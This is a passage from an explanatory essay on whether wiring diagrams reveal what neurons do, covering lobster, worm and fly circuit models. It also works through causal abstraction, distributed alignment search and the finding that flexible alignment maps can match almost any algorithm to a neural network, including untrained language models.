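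About 20% of the simulated circuits produced bursts in the right order. As a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues compared the simulations with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measurements of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst. They found 452,516 circuits that fell within the lobsters' range on all 15. These included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum, and only the seventh had to be weak. A normal rhythm is therefore poor evidence of how strong a circuit's synapses are.

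Conversely, circuits with exactly the same synaptic strengths behaved very differently when they contained different versions of the neurons. In one, a single neuron fired steadily while the other two stayed silent. Another produced the three bursts in the wrong order, and a third produced the normal rhythm. This result is more worrying for anyone who hopes to infer activity from a connectome, because a connectome shows the synapses and at best gives a rough idea of their strengths, but doesn't show how each neuron behaves on its own. According to a later study of a modified version of this circuit, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, the rhythm is more sensitive to changes in the properties that a connectome omits than in those it includes.

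In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues question whether real circuits vary as much as the simulations do. Real circuits may well vary less, because development could steer every lobster towards a similar solution. But someone would have to measure lobsters to find that out, since the wiring diagram is compatible with the other solutions too.

The gap may be easier to fill than these results suggest. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) used one simulated network as a stand-in for a brain. They gave a second network the same connections, but not the same individual neuron properties, and trained it to reproduce the activity of a few of the first network's neurons. It then predicted the activity of the remaining neurons well above chance. The predictions failed when the second network was not given the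 connectome. The number of neurons that must be recorded depends on the dimensionality of the activity, roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it, rather than on the size of the network. For example, if a thousand neurons all follow different mixtures of three signals, the dimensionality is three.

Something similar has since worked in the worm. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* describes a model that the laboratory behind the atlas trained on part of the atlas data, allowing signals to travel only along real synapses. The model predicted the responses it had not seen, including those between neurons with no synapse between them, whereas a model with a scrambled connectome did poorly. Andrew Leifer, who leads the laboratory, concludes that "most signaling is happening along the wires". The wiring was evidently more informative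 than the 2023 simulation had suggested, but recordings were needed to extract the information. Hannes Buelow of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, who was not involved, sees evidence of a causal link between wiring and activity but points out that the model does not yet show which routes the signals take.

### A fly model trained to detect motion

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) filled the gap without recording any neurons. They modelled the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects visual motion. This part consists of columns of cells, one for each facet of the eye, and the wiring repeats from column to column. Their model has 721 columns, with about 1.5 million connections and 45,669 neurons of 64 types, each corresponding to a neuron in the fly.

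The number of synapses between two neurons sets the relative strength of their connection. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell, for example, make a connection twice as strong as five would. The strength of a single synapse is unknown, but the model assumes that it is the same for every connection from an Mi1 to a T4. Each cell type also has an unknown resting voltage and response speed. The model therefore has 734 unknown numbers, compared with over a million in a model without the connectome.

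To choose the 734 numbers, the researchers assumed that the circuit's function is to estimate optic flow, the speed and direction in which each part of the image is moving. They showed the model clips from the open-source film *Sintel* and attached a decoder, a small second network that turns the activity of the model's later cells into an estimate of the motion. The decoder received only one instant of activity at a time, so it couldn't detect motion without the model. The researchers then adjusted the unknown numbers and the decoder together until the estimates were as accurate as they could make them. They trained 50 models this way.

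The models' cells behaved much like the fly's. Lappalainen and colleagues compared them with results from 26 experimental studies. Experimenters had established whether each of 32 cell types is activated by increases or decreases in light, and the models' median prediction was right for all 32. In the fly, T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, with separate subtypes for the four main directions, while the cells that feed them have no preferred direction. The models reproduced this. They also made mistakes, such as giving the cell type Tm4 the wrong response to a flash of light.

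This result looks much better than that of the 2023 worm simulation, but the worm simulation faced a harder test. It had to predict the size of each neuron's effect on each other neuron, while most of the fly predictions concern simpler properties, such as which of two kinds of change a cell responds to more strongly. Sparse wiring probably helped too. Lappalainen and colleagues tried to recover each neuron's activity from the wiring and the task in small networks that read handwritten digits. The typical correlation between the true and the recovered activity was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of the possible connections, and 0.38 when they had 80%. When rough estimates of the connections' strengths were also used, the typical correlation stayed above 0.9 at every connection density tested.

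### How much the assumed task contributes

The researchers also ran models with the full connectome but random values for the unknown numbers. These models still predicted well whether cells prefer light or dark, which suggests that this property follows largely from the wiring and which synapses inhibit. They predicted the preferred directions of motion poorly, so the assumption about the task was necessary for the most interesting predictions.

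Even training on the task did not fully determine which direction the cells preferred. In the fly, the subtype T4c responds to upward motion. The 50 models fell into three groups, in which T4c cells preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion or had no preference. Their average errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, while a network that always outputs "no motion" has an error of 5.77. The models whose T4c cells preferred downward motion were almost as good at the task as the correct ones because each decoder learned along with its model, and a decoder can treat T4c activity as a sign of downward motion just as easily as upward. Knowing the real preference of T4c was enough to identify the right group, and with it the right behaviour of two of the cell types that feed T4c. This fits Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's finding that a few recordings add a lot of information.

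Much of the interpretation also depends on the assumed task. In Marr's terms, the researchers supplied the computational level by assuming the task, then used training to find an algorithm that suits the wiring. An activity pattern in the model counts as a mistaken estimate of motion because the researchers scored the output against the true motion in the film. The connectome does not show that this is the right score. Lappalainen and colleagues note that detecting motion is only one of many things the fly's visual system does.

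The guess was based on decades of experiments connecting these cells with motion, and the predictions could have failed. The models that were better at the task also had more realistic direction preferences in T4, T5 and the cells that send them input (correlation 0.60), which is some evidence that the real circuit does something close to estimating optic flow. But several other tasks are also close to estimating optic flow. When a fly drops, the whole scene moves upward across its eyes, so a T4c cell that responds to upward motion might represent movement in the image, an object rising, or the fly's own fall. A model trained to report movement in the image cannot help researchers choose between these. And for a brain region whose purpose is unknown, they would have no comparable task to start from.

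### Real wiring against shuffled wiring

Researchers often argue that a circuit's wiring matters by showing that a model with the real connections does better than one with shuffled connections. The neurons' unknown properties can also bias this comparison. Suppose the real and shuffled wirings are equally good, and each performs the task at half of all possible settings of these properties, independently of the other. If a modeller keeps only the settings at which the real wiring works, the real wiring will succeed every time and the shuffled wiring half the time.

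Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, works out the size of this bias. If the modeller selects on the score itself and the scores follow a bell curve, the spurious advantage of the real wiring is

σ(1 − ρ)λ,

where σ is the spread of the scores, ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and λ grows as the modeller keeps fewer settings. With a spread of 0.1, a correlation of 0.5 and half of the settings kept, λ is about 0.8 and the bias is 0.04. The effect also appeared in practice. When Liu labelled one shuffled wiring "real", kept the settings that suited it and compared it with other wirings shuffled in the same way, it had an average advantage of between 0.015 and 0.18, depending on the circuit and the type of shuffling.

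Liu therefore compared real and shuffled wiring in three ways. The first was the usual method, which applies the settings that suit the real wiring to the shuffled wiring too. The second tuned the settings for each wiring separately. The third did the same but allowed only settings consistent with independent measurements of the animal.

One of the circuits was the mushroom body, where flies learn which smells go with reward or punishment. The model had to learn sixty odours in sequence and remember whether each was good or bad. In the fly, separate groups of dopamine neurons deliver reward and punishment. Mixing up their connections reduced the model's accuracy by 0.22 with reused settings, by 0.40 with separate tuning and by 0.22 within the measured range, so the claim that this separation helps learning looks sound. The results were less consistent for the connections to the output neurons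 from Kenyon cells, which respond to odours. The real wiring was more accurate than a version with shuffled cell identities by 0.09 with both reused settings and separate tuning, but less accurate by 0.09 within the measured range.

The reversal depends on the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype. The real wiring outperforms shuffled wiring if the share is below about 15% and does worse if it is above about 22%. Imaging of living flies implies about 44%. At shares close to that, the model with the real wiring hardly works. It learned at only 1 of 120 settings, and its memory was near chance, so the result doesn't justify concluding that flies would be better off with shuffled brains. Since flies do learn smells, Liu takes this failure as a sign that the model is missing something. The usual method would have hidden the problem by selecting only settings that the imaging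 rules out.

The wiring did better for the fly's compass, a circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing with a bump of activity that moves around a ring of neurons. In Liu's model of 155 neurons, the real wiring kept the bump in place in darkness at 42% of the 400 settings. The bump never stayed in place when Liu rewired the whole circuit at random while preserving each neuron's number of connections.

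Liu also tested the trained models of Lappalainen and colleagues. As a control, Liu reversed the spatial offset of every connection, which is equivalent to rotating the wiring by 180 degrees. The reversed network can do nearly as well as the original, with a typical difference in error of 0.07, provided that the decoder reads its cells the other way round. With the original decoder, the typical error rose from 5.25 to 7.01. A network whose spatial pattern of connections Liu had scrambled had a typical error of 5.74, and the reversed wiring did worse than the scrambled wiring in all 50 models. It also did worse than a constant answer of "no motion". Presumably its cells still carry good information about motion, but the original decoder interprets up as down. Retraining for 20,000 steps narrowed the gap without changing the order. A researcher who compared the networks only with the original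 decoder would have concluded that a nearly equivalent wiring was worse than a scrambled one.

### Predictions that came from wiring

The best defence of connectomics is that researchers have used wiring diagrams to predict what neurons do, and later experiments have confirmed their predictions. Kyllmann and Keesey describe several examples from the fly. One involves cells called Dm3, which had seemed to send their axons across the visual system at random. Sorting these cells by their connections revealed a third subtype that earlier methods had missed, and showed that the axons of each subtype run along one axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. Researchers used this pattern and the cells' connections with three other cell types to predict that Dm3 cells belong to a circuit for seeing shapes and edges. They made the prediction from the connectome alone, and recordings from living flies confirmed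 it.

That prediction is partly about content, so a wiring diagram can evidently help us work out what neurons represent. This is possible because the wiring of a whole nervous system reaches the sense organs and the muscles. In the fly's visual system, each column of cells corresponds to a facet of the eye, and so to a place in the visual field. The diagram of the processor stopped at the edge of the chip, so it showed no comparable connections to the outside world.

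Predictions from wiring often also rely on earlier recordings. Two subtypes of a cell called TuTuA have mirror-image connections. One receives input from the cell type LC10a and inhibits LC10c, and the other receives input from LC10c and inhibits LC10a. This suggested a switch between two streams of visual information. The idea that the information concerns small objects, such as other flies, came from recordings. The connectome also showed that the switch is connected to neurons involved in aggression, which suggested that a fly's internal state affects the switch. In a later experiment, researchers used light to make flies aggressive and found that the behaviour depended on the switch.

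LT52, a cell type that nobody had described before the connectome, shows that a wiring diagram can suggest a cell's function but not confirm it. LT52 receives input from a cell type that responds to moving objects and, through a path of only three synapses, from sensors in the fly's front legs. It appears to inhibit cells that steer the fly towards moving objects. The researchers who traced these connections proposed that LT52 stops a fly from turning towards its own leg while grooming. Recordings showed that LT52 responds more strongly to the fly's own movements than to visual objects. Testing the proposal would require silencing LT52 and seeing whether grooming flies start to turn towards their own legs.

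## A small network that compares two pairs

The model of the fly's visual system is far too large to calculate by hand, so Geiger and colleagues use a network with only thirteen variables to explain what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Its task comes from a test in animal psychology that David Premack described in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike. They are alike if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Two squares are like two smiling faces, and a square with a circle is like a smiling face with a frowning one. But two squares are unlike a smiling face with a frowning one, because only the squares match.

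Humans and chimpanzees have passed such tests, while pigeons and other primates have not. Neural networks can learn the task in a way that extends to new objects, although some researchers thought that they could not and that the task required symbols. The remaining question is whether networks use the obvious method, which is to compare the shapes, compare the faces and then compare the two results.

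To write this method as a high-level model, let A1 and A2 be the shapes (1 for a square, 0 for a circle) and A3 and A4 the faces (1 for a smile, 0 for a frown). Then

B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, and 0 otherwise,

B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, and 0 otherwise,

C = 1 if B1 = B2, and 0 otherwise.

The answer is "alike" when C is 1. These lines define a causal model, which consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule that calculates each variable's value from other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant. If someone sets B2 to 0 while both faces are smiling, the faces no longer affect B2, but C still follows its own rule, so it will be 0 if the shapes match and 1 if they don't.

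A neural network is also a causal model, with units as its variables and weighted sums as its rules. Whether it carries out the algorithm therefore depends on how this model relates to the algorithm's much less detailed one.

### Running the network by hand

The network has four inputs, x1 to x4, two layers of four units each, and one output, y. All the units use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The first layer subtracts the members of each pair in both orders:

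h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3).

At most one of h3 and h4 can be above zero, and their sum is the size of the gap between the two faces. The same goes for h1, h2 and the shapes. The second layer compares the two gaps and also passes each of them on:

k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), k3 = h1 + h2, k4 = h3 + h4.

The output is

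y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99k3 − 0.99k4),

and the answer is "alike" if y is 0 and "unlike" if it is higher.

Suppose the input is a square, a circle and two smiles. The shapes differ and the faces match, so the network should answer "unlike", and the first row of the table shows that it does. For an interchange intervention on B2, we also need a source input, here two squares, a frown and a smile. We take h3 and h4 from the source run, write them into the first run and then run the later layers.

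| Run | x1–x4 | h1–h4 | k1–k4 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | unlike |
| Source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | unlike |
| Base with h3 and h4 from the source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | alike |

The combined run gives an answer that neither input gives on its own, so the two units cannot simply be carrying the source's answer. The algorithm predicts this result because B1 is 0 on the base input and B2 is 0 on the source input, which makes C equal to 1.

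The paper's weight matrix appears to lack the minus signs on the two weights of 0.99. They are needed because with plus signs, the last run would give y = 1.98 and the wrong answer. A larger version of the network, in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), *Causal Abstraction*, subtracts these terms. The terms are unnecessary when every input is 0 or 1, but they matter when objects have other codes. If the shapes are 3 apart and the faces 1 apart, k1 + k2 is 2, which would count as "unlike" although neither pair matches. Subtracting 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 takes the sum below zero, so the answer is "alike" again.

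### Matching interventions

Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, proposed a general definition of when two causal models agree. It uses two functions. One, τ, converts a complete state of the low-level model L into a complete state of the high-level model H. The other, ω, converts interventions on L into interventions on H. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

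τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L_i is the low-level model after the intervention i, and Run gives the values that all the variables then take. In the example, i fixes h3 at 0 and h4 at 1, and ω(i) sets B2 to 0. The left side is the result of intervening on the network, running it and converting the final state. It must equal the right side, which is the result of converting the intervention first and then running the algorithm.

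This guarantees that the two models give the same results under each intervention, but not that B2 corresponds to its own separate part of the network. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) calls exact transformation "arguably too flexible". *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2019) defines a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, and describes it as the cleanest of several it discusses. In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, no two groups overlap, and the values in each group determine the value of the corresponding high-level variable. Low-level variables that belong to no group are ignored.

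In the small network, we assign the group {h1, h2} to B1, {h3, h4} to B2, and y to C, and leave k1 to k4 unused. B2 is 1 if h3 and h4 are equal and 0 if they aren't. To get from the network to the algorithm, we drop some variables, group others, and then merge values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become 0, meaning "different". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that these three steps are enough for any such grouping.

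The rule for B2 fails if an experimenter forces both h3 and h4 to 1. It would classify the faces as the same because the units are equal, but the later layers would respond to a difference of 2 and behave as if the faces were different. No input can produce this state, since x3 cannot be both larger and smaller than x4. The definition therefore leaves B2 undefined there and covers only interventions whose values can arise from inputs, which includes all interchange interventions. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, had already used the theory this way, checking an algorithm against a network by comparing the effects of matched interchange interventions. The larger hand-built network handles three shapes, which makes 81 possible inputs and 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources. A program accompanying the paper confirms that the network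 and algorithm always agree.

Lorenz and Tull (2026) write in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that researchers still don't agree on which definition of causal abstraction to use where. They propose a stronger version of constructive abstraction, in which each rule of the algorithm must correspond to an identifiable part of the low-level model. Geiger and colleagues instead loosen the definition, because the variables in trained networks are seldom in separate units.

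### Rotated variables

Suppose that two units, u and v, hold B1 and B2 in a mixed form:

u = 0.94 B1 − 0.34 B2, v = 0.34 B1 + 0.94 B2.

This is a rotation by 20 degrees, the same angle that *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses in a similar illustration. On a base input where only the shapes match, u and v are 0.94 and 0.34. On a source input where only the faces match, they are −0.34 and 0.94. If we copy v from the source to try to change B2, the units hold 0.94 and 0.94, which corresponds to B1 = 1.20 and B2 = 0.56. The intervention leaves B2 about halfway between "different" and "same" and also changes B1.

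The network contains B1 and B2 as directions rather than as individual units. If we undo the rotation, copy the value of B2, and rotate again, the units hold 0.60 and 1.28, which is exactly their state when both pairs match. A researcher who stopped before this step might conclude that the network doesn't use B1 and B2.

The function that re-describes a hidden state in this way is called the alignment map. It must be invertible, so that it loses no information and the researcher can convert back to the original units after the swap. Geiger and colleagues call the re-description a translation. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system.

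In the example, such an intervention gives u and v new values that depend on both the source and the base input, rather than fixing whole units at constants. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extended the theory to cover such operations, provided they combine like ordinary interventions. Two operations on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second operation on the same variable must override the first.

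Translations can be much stranger than rotations. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with two intermediate variables, D1 and D2. D1 is 1 if the shapes match, D2 is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs, and C copies D2. No variable in this circuit stores whether the faces match, but we can work this out, because the faces match exactly when D1 and D2 are equal. To "set B2 to 1", an experimenter has to make D2 copy D1, whatever D1 is. This works perfectly for control, and if we allow such a translation, the circuit implements the original algorithm. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that many people would still say the circuit solves the problem in a different way.

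*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) analyses a two-variable example with the same structure, in which fixing a variable at a constant turns into copying another variable. The equation for exact transformation still holds, but the high-level variables no longer have separate groups. The paper also proves that, given a fixed division into groups, a re-description preserves every constructive abstraction that uses those groups only if it does no more than change values within each group and move the variables to new positions. Any re-description that mixes groups breaks at least one of these abstractions, though it may preserve a particular one.

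### Searching for the rotation

Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a suitable rotation automatically. The researcher first chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many directions each variable may occupy. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this order of work "what-then-where". DAS then runs the network on a base input and a source input and combines the two hidden states:

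h_new = R⁻¹(P₀ R h_base + P₁ R h_source).

R is the rotation. P₁ keeps the directions that belong to B2, and P₀ keeps all the others, which may include directions with no counterpart in the algorithm. (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes these as a space for activity that makes no difference to behaviour.) R⁻¹ undoes the rotation, and the network continues from the combined state. The researcher makes the matching intervention on the algorithm to find out what the answer should be. If the network gives a different answer, gradient descent adjusts R slightly but leaves the network's weights unchanged. After many thousands of examples, R should be the rotation under which the network behaves as much like the algorithm as possible.

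The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. With two possible answers, random guessing scores about 0.5. The score depends only on final answers, so DAS provides no separate evidence about whether the directions for B2 are related to faces.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained small three-layer networks to compare pairs of objects, with each object coded as a list of random numbers. The networks made no errors on objects that had not appeared in training. A search through groups of individual units in the first layer found no good match for B1 and B2. The best IIA in that search was 0.60, and the grouping closest to the rotation DAS later found reached 0.73. After rotation, the IIA was 1.00 with eight directions for each variable in a layer of 16 units. It was 0.97 with two directions for each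 variable and 0.88 with one.

In the third layer the score fell to 0.50. By then the network has presumably combined the two comparisons into an answer, so there may be no separate B1 and B2 left to swap. An algorithm that stores the first object and leaves all the comparisons until the end would solve the task equally well, but even with rotation its IIA stayed near 0.5 in every layer. This matters because if the method gave high scores to every correct algorithm, we couldn't use it to tell which one the network uses.

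These figures are the best of three runs, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues calculated them on the same data they had used to find the rotation, which could make the results look better than they are. Sutter, Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate test data in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) and found the same pattern. Rotations worked well in the first layer and much worse in the third, while groups of unrotated units generally did worst.

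The restriction to rotations matters because, as Sutter and colleagues prove, almost any network can be matched with almost any algorithm if the alignment map may be any invertible function. One argument for the restriction is that later layers can easily read off a quantity that lies along a direction. But not every network stores quantities this way. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which a direction indicates the symbol and the distance along it indicates the symbol's position in the sequence, so no rotation can separate the two.

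### Inherited meaning

A perfect match shows that the directions for B2 play the same causal role in the network as B2 plays in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues argue that this gives the directions a meaning, provided the inputs and outputs already have meanings. The inputs x3 and x4, for example, might stand for two facial expressions and the output for "alike" or "unlike".

On that assumption, B2 meets Harding's three conditions for representing the fact that the faces match. It carries that information, because it is 1 exactly when the faces match. The algorithm uses the information to calculate C. And B2 can be wrong, since an experimenter could set it to 0 while both faces are smiling, which would make C wrong too. If h3 and h4 together do in the network what B2 does in the algorithm, it seems natural that together they should inherit B2's content.

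The small network gives this argument some support, because interventions there can rule out rival contents. The units h3 and h4 hold (1, 0) for a smile followed by a frown and (0, 1) for a frown followed by a smile, so they carry more information than B2 does. But the next layer uses only their sum, so replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) never changes any later unit, whatever the shapes are. Because the information about order is unused, "different" describes the content of h3 and h4 better than "which face is happier" does.

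What h3 and h4 represent still depends on what the inputs are connected to, as with the identical gauges on tanks of petrol and water. If an engineer connects the same network to sensors that report the directions of two arrows, h3 and h4 will represent whether the arrows point the same way. Inheritance explains how meaning could pass from the edges of a network to its middle, but it doesn't explain how the edges get their meaning.

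Even when the inputs and outputs are settled, a perfect IIA can lead us to describe what a component represents too specifically. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences that differ by one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. Adding "not" to both sentences would reverse the direction of the implication. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable for whether the differing word in the first sentence implies the one in the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. In the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, DAS found a match with an IIA of 1.00.

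Geiger, Wu and colleagues concluded that what looked like a representation of the relation between the two words at that layer of BERT was a "data structure" holding the two words. Using a second rotation within the matching directions, they separated one part for the identity of the first word from another for the identity of the second, with an IIA of up to 0.98. Swapping both words changes the relation between them, so the interventions would succeed even if BERT had not yet computed the relation.

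When they tried the same thing with the networks that compare pairs, they could not split the directions for "the first pair matches" to reveal the first object's identity (IIA was only about 0.51). They took this as evidence that the networks represent sameness separately from the objects that are the same. But a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. Sutter and colleagues also failed to manipulate the first object's identity, even with more flexible maps. Further experiments suggested that the hidden states do encode it and that their maps weren't powerful enough to use it.

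### When the network gets a pair wrong

The inheritance argument has more trouble with mistakes. B2 can be wrong in the algorithm when an experimenter forces it to be, but a representation should also be able to go wrong without outside interference. Suppose h4 is broken and always stays at 0. When the faces are a frown followed by a smile, h3 and h4 are now both 0, as they are when the faces match. The network gives the wrong answer on the 4 of 16 inputs that contain this pair. It seems obvious that h3 and h4 misrepresent the faces as matching and that this explains the wrong answers.

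But consider a second algorithm, identical to the first except that

B2* = 1 if A3 ≤ A4, and 0 otherwise.

This variable is 0 only for a smile followed by a frown, just like the comparison in the broken network. If we test interchange interventions on h3 and h4 with all 16 inputs as bases and sources, the original algorithm has an IIA of 0.75 and the new one 1.00. According to the definition, the broken network implements the new algorithm and not the original. Under the new algorithm, h3 and h4 represent that the first face is no happier than the second. This is true in the troublesome case, so the representation is no longer mistaken.

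We can do the same for any network whose mistakes are regular enough to write down. To keep calling them mistakes, we need one of Geiger and colleagues' reasons for preferring the less accurate algorithm: simplicity, better predictions, or correction by a larger system.

Simplicity and prediction don't help much with the broken unit. "No happier than" is about as simple as "the same as", although the original algorithm has the small advantage of using one kind of comparison throughout. If we add a neutral face with the code 0.5, the new algorithm correctly predicts that the broken network will treat a frown followed by a neutral face as a match, while the original algorithm predicts that it won't. Judged by these predictions, the broken network is correctly doing a slightly different task.

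A simple rule is more useful when its exceptions are rare and unrelated. If a network compares thousands of objects correctly and fails on one odd pair, adding a special clause for that pair makes the rule more accurate but hardly more informative. But a simple description can fit a system well without being a standard the system ought to meet. For example, an ellipse describes the orbit of Mars well, and the small deviations caused by Jupiter's gravity are not mistakes.

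That leaves correction by a larger system, which seems to matter more here than a good fit does. If a trainer penalises the answer "alike" when one pair is two squares and the other is a frown and a smile, and the network changes until it stops giving that answer, there is a reason to describe the earlier state as an error. But that reason comes from the training, so a researcher couldn't have found it by intervening on h3 and h4 and would have to know what the trainer was rewarding.

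An IIA below 1 does not imply that a network makes mistakes of this sort. The trained networks that scored 0.97 with two directions for each variable answered every ordinary question correctly and departed from the algorithm only after interventions. The broken network, by contrast, often answers wrongly but matches its own algorithm perfectly. IIA is also an average, so a network that fails on one input in a million would score almost 1. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern instead measure an approximation by its worst case, so a single wrong answer counts in full.

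Once someone has settled what the network is supposed to compute, interventions are good at locating a fault. The undamaged network also makes mistakes when the objects' codes are very uneven. When the shapes are 200 apart and the faces 1 apart, neither pair matches, but y is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01 and the answer is "unlike". Here h3 and h4 are in the right state. If we copy them into a run where the shapes are only 1 apart, the answer is "alike", as it should be. So the fault lies in the later layers, which in effect ignore the smaller gap whenever the other is more than 199 times as large. In the network with the broken unit, copying h3 and h4 from a run with a frown and a smile reproduces the wrong answer, so the fault is in those units, provided that the task was to tell whether the faces match.

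## Untrained language models that pass the test for an algorithm

The claim that h3 and h4 compare the faces depends on an alignment map. The maps so far have been simple, using either the units themselves or a rotation of them, but causal abstraction allows any invertible function, however complicated. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that the test excludes almost nothing when all such functions are allowed. If a network meets five conditions, every algorithm that solves its task is an abstraction of it.

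That includes some unlikely algorithms. In the task with two pairs, an algorithm can get the right answer without comparing anything, by counting the squares and smiles from left to right and answering "alike" if the total is even. For a square, a circle and two smiles, the count is three, so the algorithm correctly answers "unlike". According to the theorem, any network that meets the conditions implements both this algorithm and the one that compares the pairs.

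### Five conditions

1. It is possible to list all the inputs, even if the list never ends. Texts qualify, because there are only so many texts of each length, and so do digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one hidden state that leads to it. This need not be a state that any input produces.
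4. The network is large enough for every variable in the algorithm to have a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task when nobody interferes with it.

The hand-built network of the previous section breaks the rule against losing information. Its units h1 and h2 are both zero whether the input is two squares or two circles, so no map could recover the number of squares from them. Larger networks seem to keep more information. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, satisfies the rule with probability 1 if its weights are random and its numbers have unlimited precision. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a trained network that compares pairs and found that no two produced the same hidden state.

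None of the conditions concerns the steps by which the network reaches its answer.

### A map that works as a lookup table

We can illustrate the proof by numbering the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Because no two inputs share a hidden state, the map can translate each state into any coordinates we choose. We choose the input's number for every coordinate, so with two coordinates, input 3 becomes (3, 3) and input 7 becomes (7, 7). Each coordinate identifies the input, so either one is enough to work out the value of any variable in any algorithm. We let the first coordinate stand for B2 and keep the other as the spare.

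Suppose input 3 is a square, a circle and two smiles, and input 7 is two squares, a frown and a smile. An interchange intervention copies the first coordinate of input 7 into the run on input 3, which gives (7, 3). No input produces this pair, so the map can translate it back into any hidden state not already in use. The pair also determines the algorithm's answer. The shapes come from input 3 and the faces from input 7, and both differ, so the answer is "alike". We therefore choose a hidden state from which the later layers output "alike". The third condition guarantees at least one such state, and a small enough change to it doesn't change the output, so there are infinitely many. Every mixed pair can therefore have its own state, which keeps the map invertible.

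To match the counting algorithm instead, we let the first coordinate stand for the count after three objects. That count is 2 for input 7. The last face of input 3 is a smile, which brings the total to 3, so (7, 3) now has to go to a state that leads to "unlike". Once we change that entry in the table and others like it, the same network implements a different algorithm.

When the base and source are the same input, the map returns the original hidden state and the network gives its usual answer, so the proof needs a network that solves the task. Apart from that, the network supplies only distinct hidden states and a final answer for each, while the map carries out the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

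### Can anyone find such a map?

A map may exist but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the units as they are. The linear maps were rotations like those in DAS. The non-linear maps were built from a reversible neural network, a stack of layers whose input can be recovered exactly from its output. They measured IIA on data they had not used in training.

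On the task of comparing pairs, rotations worked well in the first layer and badly in the third, but with non-linear maps IIA was close to 1 in every layer. A researcher who used only rotations would therefore conclude that the two comparisons exist separately early in the network and not later, a difference that the non-linear maps don't show. The most complex maps also reached an IIA above 80% on an untrained network with random weights, where guessing would score 50%.

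The exception was the algorithm that stores the first object, which even the flexible maps failed to match. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples. With 1,280,000 examples, it did not get past 55% even on its training data, presumably because it was too small to hold a lookup table for so many inputs.

The experiments with language models used indirect object identification. Given "Anna and Ben went to the market. Ben handed a pear to", a model should continue with "Anna". The hypothesised algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the names follow the order ABBA, as they do here, or ABAB. The algorithm answers with the first name for ABBA and the second for ABAB. Copying the variable's value from an ABAB sentence into the run on this example should therefore change the answer to "Ben".

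Sutter and colleagues tested four models from Pythia, a family of open language models released with snapshots from training. The models have 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and only the two larger ones ever learn the task. Yet with non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of all four sizes. It also matched the trained versions of the two smallest models, which still can't do the task, though less accurately than before training. One possible reason for the drop is that small models' hidden states tend to become confined to a narrow range of directions late in training, which makes them harder for a map to separate.

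An untrained model does not tend to name the person who receives the pear. But its hidden state depends on every word of the sentence, and some hidden states lead to "Anna" and others to "Ben". The map learned everything else from a million example interventions, each labelled with the algorithm's answer.

These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. Strictly speaking, the algorithm isn't an abstraction of an untrained model, because their outputs differ when nobody intervenes. IIA doesn't detect this difference because it scores only the runs in which a researcher has made a swap. Researchers can easily catch such cases by checking whether the model does the task. Harding's requirement of use also excludes them, because a model can't be using information to perform a task it doesn't perform.

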